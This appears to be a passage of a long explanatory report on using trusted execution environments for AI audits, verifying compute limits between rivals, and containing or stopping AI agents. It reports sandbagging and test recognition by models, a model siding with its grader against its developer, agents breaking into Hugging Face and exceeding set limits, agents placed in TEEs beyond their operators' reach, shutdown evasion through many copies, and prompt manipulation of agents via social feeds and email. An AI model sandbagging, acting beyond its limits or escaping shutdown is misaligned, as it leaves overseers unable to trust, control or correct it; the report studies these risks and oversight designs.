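|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Weights, test code and dataset to a score, and the same weights to each answer | The auditor and the regulator |
| Zero-knowledge evaluation | Committed weights to their outputs on a dataset | The auditor and the developer |
| AICert | Training code and data to the finished weights | It involves no test |

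A developer could combine them into a chain that links the training data to the weights, the weights to a score, and the score to the answer on a user's screen. The Gemini pilot covered only the middle link. Its procedure ends when the evaluator receives the results, so it doesn't show that Google's customers use the weights that AVERI tested.

### What a signed score leaves open

If the hardware works and nobody has stolen a key, a signed result shows that particular weights got a particular score on a particular test, but not whether the test was any good.

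The Cambridge prototype shows how much a score depends on the test code. Its enclave run scored 51.4% on MMLU, or 57.4% excluding answers that the software couldn't parse. The 16-bit version scored 58.9%, and Llama's published score, from prompts that included five worked examples, is 66.7%. A TEE could produce a valid signature for any of these figures. Users can't easily tell which kind they are looking at, because the questions are kept secret from the public as well as from the developer. They depend on the regulator, or someone else who has seen the test, to say what it measures.

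Even a well-made test may not predict much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results are hard to apply outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. A benchmark can also miss a deliberate change to a model. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, Mithril edited an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, and the model's score on a standard benchmark hardly changed.

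A developer can also test many variants and report only the best score. MINT Research notes that Meta tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants each had a 50% chance of getting any question right, their scores on a 500-question test would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and the best score would average about 54.5%. The TEE would sign that score just as it would the others. The remedy is to require every audit a developer starts to appear in the public log, including abandoned ones, because whoever rents the machine can switch it off before an audit finishes.

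A model can also sandbag, or underperform on purpose. A developer could train its model to fail questions about dangerous biology unless the prompt contains a password. Keeping the test questions secret prevents the developer from training on them, but the model only has to recognise the subject. A model might also sandbag without its developer's knowledge, if it has learned to recognise tests and has some reason to score low. In either case, the TEE runs the model correctly and signs a misleadingly low score. An auditor may be able to bring out the hidden ability by training the model a little further, but that requires permission to change the weights.

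The hash of the weights also leaves out most of the product. A company can keep the same weights but change the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation), remove a filter or connect the model to new tools. An attestation that covers more than the weights can reveal some of these changes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose published policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. Tools outside the TEE, such as a web search or a customer's own agent software, can still change from one day to the next.

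The test system can also change during the test. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that if a very capable model altered its own weights or the software testing it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. That would require the TEE to keep measuring its software as it runs, which an ordinary launch measurement doesn't do.

### Audits that look inside the model

Some audits require access to a model's internals as well as its answers. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention activation probing, in which an evaluator reads the values that pass between a model's layers and looks for signs of, say, deception. They also mention steering, or altering those values to see how the model's behaviour changes. Evaluators who do this work today often get direct access to the weights, but mainly if they work for the developer or have a close relationship with it.

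A TEE could support these methods, since the auditor's code runs where the weights are readable. The code could train a probe, alter the activations or train the model further, then release only a summary. This suits an auditor who knows in advance what to measure. Research on a model's internals is more often exploratory, and each surprising result leads to another experiment. If both organisations had to approve every experiment as slowly as in the 2024 pilot, a hundred experiments would take 47 hours of joint calls. Approving a general set of tools in advance would save much of that time, but it is harder to stop general tools from leaking information.

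Activations can give away the weights, which is why the developer can't simply allow the auditor to export them. A layer's main operation is a matrix multiplication, y = Wx. Take the matrix

W = (2 1; 5 3)

The input (1, 0) gives (2, 5), the first column of W, and the input (0, 1) gives (1, 3), the second. An auditor usually can't choose what reaches an inner layer, but could solve for W using the outputs from any two inputs that aren't multiples of each other. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and as many outputs, 8,192 suitable input-output pairs are enough to calculate all 67 million weights. The developer would therefore want to release only a summary, such as the percentage of prompts on which a probe detected deception, and the auditor wouldn't have the raw data that might explain it.

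Hiding the architecture makes such work even harder. An auditor can't place a probe in the twentieth layer without knowing that the layer exists and what it outputs. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues hope that auditors will be able to submit experiments without learning architectural details, but neither pilot tested this.

Tests of the finished weights miss some of the evidence. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that signs of scheming may appear partway through training and no longer be visible by release. According to MINT Research, Apollo wants outside assessors to examine intermediate versions of a model, the data and rewards used in training, and the developer's responses to warning signs. In one of Apollo's experiments on an OpenAI model, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, and an earlier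 version did so 40% of the time. A TEE could run tests on the intermediate versions, and certificates like AICert's could show which data produced each one. But an assessor has to read engineers' messages and question them to find out why they ignored a warning.

An audit's scope also depends on what the developer agrees to. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three independent researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced the behaviour. A TEE would not have changed that agreement, but a law might change such terms. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to commission annual independent compliance audits.

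## Could rival companies or states use them to verify limits on AI?

A signed audit shows how one model scored on one test. To enforce a limit on AI development, an inspector also has to know what a developer's other machines are doing.

On July 28, 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Fortune (2026) reports experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. The labs therefore want government-backed rules that bind every company at once, and a way to verify that the slowdown is happening. Rival states have the same problem, but there is no government above them that can send inspectors.

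### What an inspector has to check

Most proposals start with declarations. The operator of a data centre, whether a company or a state, reports the AI work done there, much as states report nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Gloria Z splits the inspector's job into three parts:

- Accuracy means that the declarations describe the work truthfully.
- Policy-adherence means that the declared work obeys the rules.
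- Completeness means that the operator did no other work, or at most a known small amount.

A company might declare that its 10,000 GPUs only run approved models for customers. To check accuracy, an inspector confirms that the model named in each declaration produced the answers. To check policy-adherence, she confirms that the model is on the approved list and that requests pass through any required safety filters. To check completeness, she confirms that none of the GPUs are training a new model. She must do all this without learning the weights, the code or the customers' prompts.

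*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, covers only operators that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes universities and small firms. It also distinguishes checking compliance with a rule from choosing the rule. Even if an inspector confirmed beyond doubt that a model stayed under a limit on training computation, the model could still be dangerous.

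### Recomputing a sample

Accuracy is the easiest of the three to test, because an inspector can have some of the work repeated and compare the results. The steps below add detail to a method that Gloria Z outlines.

1. For each job, the operator records the time, the server, and hashes of the model, the input and the output. It mixes a secret random number into each hash, so that nobody can identify a short prompt by hashing guesses.
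2. The operator combines all the declarations into a single hash and gives it to the inspector. After that, it can't change any of them unnoticed.
3. All traffic in and out of the data centre passes, encrypted, through a gateway that both sides have examined. The inspector picks some of this traffic at random.
4. The operator shows which declaration covers each picked item, and proves that the declaration was among those it committed to.
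5. A protected machine receives the model and the input, checks them against the hashes, runs the job again and compares the output. It tells the inspector only whether the results match.

Step 2 uses a Merkle tree. The operator hashes the declarations in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. To prove that a declaration belongs to the tree, the operator reveals only the neighbouring hash at each level. That takes 3 hashes for 8 declarations and 20 for a million.

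Rerunning a small random sample of jobs can expose large-scale fraud. If 1% of the declarations are false, 300 random checks have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing them all. Rerunning 300 jobs out of a million adds almost nothing to the data centre's workload. But if only one declaration in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have a 97% chance of finding none of the false ones. Sampling therefore suits rules against large diversions of computing power better than rules against a single forbidden request.

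Comparing the outputs is difficult because a rerun can differ from the original even when the operator is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU may change the order depending on how many requests it handles at once, and a tiny difference can occasionally change a word in the answer. The inspector has to allow for this, but allowing too much would let an operator substitute a slightly cheaper model. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The pilot combines devices that copy network traffic with DiFR, a method for checking answers despite such differences.

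Training needs a different version of the check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proof-of-learning, in which the developer regularly saves the weights and records the data used between saves. The inspector picks one interval, repeats the training steps from the saved weights on the same data, and checks whether the result matches the next saved weights. Replaying one interval in a thousand takes a thousandth of the original run's computation. However, each step of a frontier run involves thousands of GPUs, so even a short replay may need a large protected cluster, and confidential computing has so far worked mainly within one server. A cheater might also prepare false code and data that pass a partial replay. The RAND-led paper lists tests for such forgeries as an open research problem.

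### What confidential computing adds

In the recomputation scheme, a TEE would be the protected machine in step 5, running a checking program that both sides had agreed on.

TEEs could also run on the production servers. Gloria Z suggests that the serving software could send every request through safety classifiers, record the computing power used and regularly add a summary to a public log. An inspector who had reviewed that software could then ask any server for an attestation, just as a user's app does. This would check whether every request followed policy, instead of only a sample. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building software of this kind. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that the software would run in TEEs on AI chips, determine whether a chip is running a particular model or training one, and send out only a yes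 or a no.

Much of the scheme works without a TEE, since hashing, random selection and copying network traffic need no special processor. The rerun could happen on an ordinary cluster with no outside connection, in a room that both sides guard. The RAND-led paper calls for building small clusters of this sort. Combining joint guarding with a TEE would work better than using either alone, partly because neither side could fit a memory-tapping device without the other noticing.

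A zero-knowledge proof could replace the rerun for inference. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic partners released a prototype called FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports its speed on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. One H100 proves about 110 tokens per second, and a verifier needs about 17 seconds to check the proof for a 1,024-token request. Earlier systems took minutes to prove one run of a much smaller model.

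Proving a request takes about 72 times as much GPU work as answering it, but proving one request in a thousand, chosen at random afterwards, would add only about 7% to the total. FlashProve is designed for clients who want to check replies they receive, so an inspector who isn't allowed to see conversations would need a version that works from hashes. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026), the company says such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements. They could help with accuracy, but they can't show what the GPUs were doing the rest of the time.

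### The work that nobody declares

An attestation has the same limitation. It describes one confidential virtual machine, and its hypervisor can start another. The first might run an approved model with every filter and log in place, while the second trains a forbidden one. Because the hardware isolates the two, the first can't detect the second. Every report the inspector receives would be genuine, and she would have no reason to suspect that any were missing.

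Gloria Z works out how much a small gap matters. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, that each can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that the operator hides 1% of the total:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ hidden operations per second
10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

The target of 10²⁴ operations is the strict threshold in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Gloria Z rounds the time the hidden run would take to reach it to about 100 days, assuming the GPUs are fully busy. Real training never keeps them fully busy, and at 40% use the run would take about 289 days. Either way, an operator could cross the threshold within a year while correctly declaring 99% of its work.

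How serious this is depends on the limit and the size of the data centre. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Reaching that with the same hidden share would take more than three years at full use, or nearly eight at 40%. But in a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, 1% is ten times as much computing power, so the time falls to 116 or 289 days. An inspector therefore can't allow every operator the same percentage of error, because the share that can go unexplained shrinks as the operator gets bigger.

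The operator can also divide the hidden work between sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One run exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, so there would have been little unusual traffic to notice. Better training methods also reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability, so any fixed threshold becomes weaker over time.

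### Accounting for every chip

Several measures would help an inspector estimate how much computing a data centre really did, so that she could subtract what it declared.

**Power metering.** Data centres already meter electricity, and GPUs draw more of it when they work, but a small hidden training run could be hard to detect. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. At the H100's rated 700 watts each, 10,000 GPUs draw 7,000 kilowatts. A hidden run like BLOOM's would add about 2%, which could easily be hard to distinguish from daily variation in customers' requests. To find it, the inspector would need to predict how much power the declared work should take. If the prediction were loose, the operator could claim that its software is less efficient than it is and use the difference for secret work. Rerunning jobs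 and timing them would expose some of these false claims.

**Network metering.** Training and inference produce different patterns of traffic between chips. Network taps, proposed in the RAND-led paper, copy this traffic so that a trusted machine can compare it with the declarations. Confidential computing can limit this comparison. If the GPUs encrypt their connections, the copied traffic shows how much data passed but not what it contained, unless the trusted machine has the keys.

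In a memory challenge, an inspector can demand a quick calculation that needs all of a declared model's weights. If the weights take up 60 gigabytes, a GPU that holds them in its own memory can read them in about 0.02 seconds at 3,000 gigabytes per second. If the operator has moved them out to make room for a secret job, fetching them over a 60-gigabyte-per-second link takes one second, and the delay reveals the move. The test shows only what was in memory at that moment, so the challenges must be frequent and unpredictable. The operator could also keep a small secret job in whatever memory the declared model leaves free. Amodo is working on memory wipes, which could clear that space.

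**Limits on interconnection.** Large training runs need fast links between many GPUs, while inference can run on small groups of them. One proposal would allow fast links within an approved group of chips and limit links outside the group to less than one gigabyte per second. The operator of a data centre under such a limit could serve customers but would struggle to join its chips into one big training cluster. Advances that let developers train models over the internet weaken this measure.

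The most thorough proposal, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes in detail, is Petrie and colleagues' **guarantee processor**. This second processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, and all instructions and data pass through it. It counts operations, keeps hashes of the training data and can erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip if someone breaks in. Because a second virtual machine's work would also have to pass through it, it could support the claim that the chip did nothing else, which attestation of a single virtual machine can't. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip, and Petrie and colleagues expect that strong physical security could take several years to achieve.

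A simpler counter could go on the chip itself. The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. A more secure design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The taxonomy cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years for enough new chips to replace old ones. An agreement made before then would need another way to verify compliance.

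### How ready are these measures?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms in April 2026. A "deployable" mechanism has working systems or prototypes, and a "near-term" one can be engineered without new fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. The ratings are based on published work, not tests, and the paper used the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

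| Measure | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable |
| Power metering | Deployable for rough detection, near-term for recognising AI work |
| Classifying work from power, traffic and chip activity | Deployable if the operator cooperates, near-term if it tries to hide |
| Registry of chips | Near-term |
| Checking a chip's location by software | Near-term |
| Limits on interconnection | Near-term for outside equipment, speculative on the chip |
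| Attesting AI work with TEEs | Requires R&D |
| Proof-of-learning | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processors | Requires R&D |
| Memory challenges | Not rated |

The measures a treaty between rivals would need most are the least ready. Those available today mostly depend on the operator not trying very hard to cheat. For example, classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them on training disguised as other work.

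The low rating for TEEs should be adjusted somewhat, because it rests partly on the claim that confidential computing can't cover several GPUs, which is no longer true within a server. But the rating also reflects the high standard of evidence a treaty would require, which newer GPUs haven't changed.

### Six layers instead of one

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* doesn't expect any single mechanism to be enough. It draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six largely independent layers:

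1. Security features in the AI chips, including confidential computing.
2. Network taps, with guarantee processors as one version.
3. Sensors for power use and other physical signals.
4. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Each state's own intelligence work.

In principle, each layer could verify an agreement by itself if states fully developed it. If each layer had an even chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it one time in 64. Their failures would probably be related, because a state that controls a data centre can interfere with the chips, taps and sensors together and also threaten the staff. The first three layers share many technical weaknesses, so adding the last three probably helps more than the number of layers suggests.

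The three human layers are available with relatively little preparation, according to the paper, but it is unclear how well they would work against loyal or frightened employees. The paper predicts that operators could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. A big advantage of taps and sensors over new chips is that engineers can add some versions to existing data centres.

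Taps and sensors in known data centres can't detect a secret one. To find it, states would combine satellite images, electricity records and intelligence with a registry of where chips go after they leave the factory. Fewer than two dozen plants made the most advanced chips in 2023, so tracking the chips from the start is more realistic than searching for them later.

Location checks could show whether a registered chip has moved. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. But someone who had extracted the chip's key could answer from the expected place while the chip ran elsewhere. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA is introducing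 location verification for companies outside the US that rent out GPUs, without giving a start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That could often be enough to reveal smuggling to another country, but not to identify the building the chip is in.

### Will private inference pay for it?

Gloria Z is optimistic about the cost. Private AI services like those of Apple, Google and WhatsApp already need sound attestation, public logs and software that outsiders can audit, and a treaty inspector needs the same things. Customers' demand for privacy would therefore pay for much of the technology, and governments would only have to add their own checks. That would be far easier than persuading very large companies to install equipment they have no use for.

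The argument is convincing for accuracy and policy-adherence but not for completeness, because customers have no reason to pay for completeness. Someone who sends a medical question to an AI service wants to know that the machine handling it is secure, but doesn't care whether another machine in the building is training a model. Private inference also does little to make training verifiable.

Commercial TEEs guard against dishonest administrators, but a state that breaks a treaty controls its own buildings and may have leverage over the chipmaker. Gloria Z concedes that companies gain little from protecting against such an adversary. She adds that tedious checks tend to become lax over time, until a program that should verify a signature accepts an empty one.

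*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is somewhat more hopeful about tampering. It argues that even a state couldn't open and alter thousands of chips one by one, and that the hardware only needs to show evidence of tampering, as IAEA seals do. This argument is reasonable for attacks that change a chip. A stolen attestation key is more dangerous because it can be used to fake reports from machines that don't exist. A registry of chips would limit this, since an inspector would notice a thousand servers reporting under one chip's identity. A flaw that a chip maker planted in every chip would be worse still, and a registry wouldn't reveal it.

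The leading makers of these chips are American, so China would have to trust evidence from its rival's companies, which it has shown little willingness to do. Free Times mentions a 2025 dispute over NVIDIA, after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Open chip designs might help, but states would also need to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, which the RAND-led paper lists as an unsolved problem.

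Agreements between companies in one country are much more realistic. The government can order inspections, obtain cloud providers' billing records and punish false declarations. Companies that tried to evade a rule would mostly do so through software, and existing protections such as signed firmware can prevent much of that. The physical attacks remain possible, but a company would have to hide them from its own employees as well as the authorities.

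### How much doubt can a state accept?

Even good technology would leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Neither figure came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which required intrusive inspection.

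The article's main argument is that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Measurements precise enough to find 1% of hidden work might also reveal how efficiently a rival trains its models. If the parties make the measurements less precise to protect that secret, doubts about hidden work return, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use them to demand more intrusive checks. Privacy technologies are meant to break this cycle by releasing only the answer to an agreed question. They can do this for a question like "Did this model produce this output?" but are less help with "Is there anything else?", because the inspector doesn't know in advance where to look.

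According to the article, a weaker agreement is more plausible than a cap. The United States and China would announce large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Neither would have to stop its runs, and both would avoid surprises. A state that expected a small lead to bring lasting dominance would still have little reason to join.

A more demanding proposal, known as Plan A, would register and inspect chip factories, buyers and data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan by comparing these rules with those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which factories and pharmacies follow without much effect on the price. The comparison seems fair for registration, but Plan A would also eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time, and the medicine rules give no foreign government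 a similar power. The RAND-led paper suggests that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. This would prevent one state from shutting down a rival that has broken no rule, but if both states must agree, a violator could block enforcement against itself.

### Steps since the calls to pace AI

Verification has more political support than it had a year ago, but there are still few working systems. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) described the people working on it as a small group of engineers. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress recommend that the US speed up the development of tools for agreements between parties that distrust each other. They aren't sure that pacing AI would do more good than harm, but think it will be impossible without such preparation.

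The most informative work may be Lucid's test site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods on H100 servers inside a research cluster. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Together with Amodo's recomputation pilot, the site should begin to replace estimates with measurements of what operators could hide. The descriptions of both projects come from Amodo's own article, which gives no results yet.

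Other steps depend on people and disclosure. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI is allowing some form of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. OpenAI has also published its base models' perplexity over time, which measures how well they predict text, and suggested using it to track and pace progress. The reliability of such a figure depends on the company reporting it. An attested test could confirm the figure for a model the company submits, but it wouldn't reveal a better model the company kept back.

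Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, expects a deadly AI accident to push the American and Chinese leaders into a sudden agreement. But he told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to check China's compliance with confidence doesn't exist today. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably require states to shut down data centres and watch them with inspectors and satellites. David adds that better verification would let states turn the machines back on for permitted work, which would make a pause much easier to accept.

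## Can they contain an AI system, or put one beyond its overseers' reach?

A TEE protects the program inside it from the outside world, but doesn't by itself contain that program. A sandbox contains a program by limiting the files, networks and tools it can use. Engineers can combine the two, as in the Cambridge audit prototype, which ran test code in a sandbox within a TEE. With a TEE alone, a model can still send emails, run code or spend money through any connection its software allows, and attestation only confirms that the software is the approved version. In 2026, AI agents at more than one developer acted outside the limits their developers had set, and encrypting the agents' memory would not have stopped them.

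### A box made of encryption

In 2010 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed an extremely strict sandbox. He imagined a very capable AI system that nobody trusts, running on a computer with no outside connections. The computer still gives off heat and radio waves, which vary with the program it runs, and it is hard to say what a system much more intelligent than its makers could do with them. His answer was to run the system under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data it can't read. These steps fill in a few details of his outline:

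1. The overseers create a public key and a secret key, and keep the secret key on a separate machine.
2. They use the public key to encrypt the system's code and all the information it needs.
3. A host computer runs the encrypted program for a fixed number of steps, since it can't tell when the program has finished.
4. The overseers destroy the system but keep its encrypted answer. A checking program, also under encryption, tests the answer and produces one encrypted bit: 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail.
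5. The overseers decrypt that bit. They decrypt the answer only if the bit is 1.

The guarantee comes from a proof by contradiction. Let A be the untrusted system and B a harmless program of the same size. If running A under encryption could have a detectable effect outside, such as warming the room in a pattern, an observer without the secret key could tell an encrypted A from an encrypted B. But if the encryption is secure, nobody can do that with any feasible amount of computing. So until someone decrypts something, running A affects the world in the same way as running B.

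This kind of containment relies on a mathematical assumption that nobody has proved, which is a concern if the AI system inside may be better at mathematics than any human. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* looks at encryption schemes that would avoid the assumption, but they work only on quantum computers.

The box would also be extremely slow. Yu and colleagues estimated about 97 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, and at that rate a million tokens of reasoning would take about three years. Christiano's box would also encrypt the model's weights, which takes more computation, and a system dangerous enough to need the box would probably be far larger. The system inside couldn't search the web, use tools or talk to customers, and AI companies make their money from systems that do. A company would accept these limits only if it already thought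 the system was very dangerous.

### What comes out of the box, and who opens it

The guarantee ends when the overseers read the answer, which could be a persuasive essay that manipulates them or a useful program with a hidden flaw.

Restricting the answers an AI system can give limits how much information it can send out. If a question has exactly one correct answer that a program can check, such as the two prime factors of a large number with the smaller one first, the system can only give the answer or withhold it. If 1,024 answers would pass the check, the system's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. An essay can carry far more, and no known program can check that an essay is harmless.

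Christiano's example was to ask the system to design a second AI, and to release the design only if the checking program could certify that the second AI was safe. He accepted that such certification is probably incredibly difficult. The system might also not cooperate. His follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, compares the system to a genie who hates its owner, can speak only through a filter, and could choose not to help if it suspected a trick.

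Whoever holds the secret key also gains a lot of power, because they alone can use a very capable system and can release it from containment. The overseers could split the key among five organisations so that any three must cooperate to decrypt an answer. This would stop any single organisation from using the system secretly, but three could still do so together. Publishing every answer would prevent this secrecy, but it would also expose the public to any manipulative answers.

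### Agents whose keys no human holds

Some developers use TEEs to put an agent beyond anyone's control, including their own. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) studied these agents in *Trustless Autonomy*, using 13 interviews and ten recorded talks. Software inside a TEE holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet and the passwords to the agent's accounts. Attestation can show that this software has no function for revealing them. One developer said that his agent registered its own accounts and posted on Twitter, and that he could not get into its Twitter or email account.

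People who deposit funds with an ordinary trading agent have to trust its developer, who could empty the wallet. An agent that holds its own keys is attractive because nobody can steal the money. Hu and colleagues found that distrust of human operators was the main motive for building such agents. Most of their participants were builders, often recruited through one another, so the paper is better evidence of what builders hope for than of how the agents behave.

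Truth Terminal, a chatbot that appeared in 2024, ran a Twitter account and obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its fans then launched a cryptocurrency whose value briefly reached $1 billion. The chatbot's creator considered placing its assets in a charitable trust, with trustees to guide its development. Hu and Rong (2026) point out in *Sovereign Agents* that Twitter could have suspended the chatbot's account at any time.

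The second experiment, tee_hee_he, put more out of its developers' reach. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), an Intel TEE generated the agent's social media and wallet credentials and kept them inside. No developer could act as the agent during the run, but a timed release allowed for recovery.

Spore.fun went furthest. Its agents ran in TEEs on the Phala network, and each issued its own cryptocurrency token. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could produce two "children" once its token reached a set valuation, the token's holders voted on the children's traits, and weak agents dropped out. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) treats the project as an experiment in open-ended evolution.

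Spore.fun also shows that sealing an agent's memory doesn't protect the agent from what it reads. People flooded one agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token until it acted as if it owned that token. The TEE didn't block this because the approved program was reading its feed as designed.

### Who can still switch the agent off?

A TEE prevents the operator from reading or altering the agent, but it doesn't guarantee the agent keeps running. The operator still supplies the electricity, processor time and network connection, and can cut off any of them. Allen and colleagues distinguish intelligence autonomy, an agent's ability to decide what to do, from execution autonomy, its ability to keep running without anyone's permission, and giving an agent a wallet provides neither.

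If the TEE holds the only copy of the wallet's key, nobody can ever spend the money once the agent is switched off. An operator who owns the machine could first try to extract the key with a memory-bus attack. This would give an overseer a last resort, but a thief could use the same attack.

Copies on many hosts make switching off much less reliable. Suppose that each host has a 90% chance of complying with a request to stop an agent, and that the hosts decide independently. The chance that every copy stops is

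1 copy: 0.9 = 90%
10 copies: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%
50 copies: 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

One surviving copy may be enough to start others. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a line of copies persists if new ones appear faster than people can take them down. TEEs make copies harder to take down, because a host can't see what it is running. Hu and Rong observe that each party that supplies part of the infrastructure can then reasonably disclaim responsibility for the agent.

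However, the copies usually share a dependency that overseers can target. Many agents get their answers from a model on a company's servers, and the company can close the account. One developer told Hu and colleagues that most of today's agents collapse when they lose their data feeds or their access to such services. An agent that runs its own open-weight model in the TEE wouldn't depend on a company's model, but it would need expensive hardware and a way to pay for it. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods, though they expected this to become possible soon.

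An agent can be independent without being dangerous, and *on the loose* treats "self-sovereign" and "rogue" as related but different properties. But people may discover that an agent is harmful only after they have given up the means to stop it.

### Designs that leave someone in control

Hu and colleagues see a dilemma, because nobody can stop a faulty agent without a kill switch, but adding one puts a human back in control and defeats the purpose of the design. The dilemma seems less severe than they suggest, because the power to stop an agent is separate from the power to take its money. The program in the TEE could accept a stop command from named people and still have no command that reveals the key. Those people could interrupt the agent, and perhaps threaten to, but they couldn't take its depositors' money.

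**Attested stop conditions.** A developer can build a stopping rule into the approved program, and attestation then shows that the rule is there. A developer whom Hu and colleagues interviewed said that Spore.fun's server stopped running an agent if the market value of its token fell for two weeks. Hu and Rong write that even the developers can't terminate a Spore.fun agent. These accounts can both be true if the rule is automatic and nobody can trigger it at will. But the rule depends only on the token's market value, so a harmful agent with a rising token would keep running.

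A better rule would stop the agent unless it received a newly signed permission every day. Overseers could then stop every copy, wherever it was running, by withholding the permission. The program would need a clock that the host can't set back. But another developer warned that it is very hard to prove an agent has stopped for good. Attestation can't rule out a copy on another machine.

**Keys shared among several people.** The developer who described Spore.fun's stop rule also said his company offers a key management system that lets one person, several people together or a vote recorded on a blockchain control an agent's updates and execution. Different actions should probably require different numbers of people. Requiring three of five keyholders to change the agent prevents one corrupt keyholder from hijacking it. But if stopping it also takes three, three corrupt or frightened keyholders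 can keep a harmful agent running by refusing to stop it. Letting any one of the five stop it avoids this, but would lead to some needless stops.

A TEE can help contain an agent that runs outside it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes services such as Turnkey, which keep the signing key in a TEE and sign a transaction only if it meets the owner's rules, for example a daily spending limit. The TEE protects the key from the agent as well as from intruders.

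Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested a similar arrangement for agents that sign documents and software. A single malicious email had recently made a widely used agent framework leak its keys. Their system compares hashes to prevent substitution when the operator has approved an exact file in advance, and asks a human reviewer when the operator has approved nothing. The less the operator can specify beforehand, the more the protection depends on the reviewer's judgement, and reviewers who receive hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

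*AESP* (2026) also keeps a human in charge. It derives each agent's key from its owner's master key, and the owner can freeze any agent. But it isolates the keys in software, so it offers less protection against someone who controls the computer.

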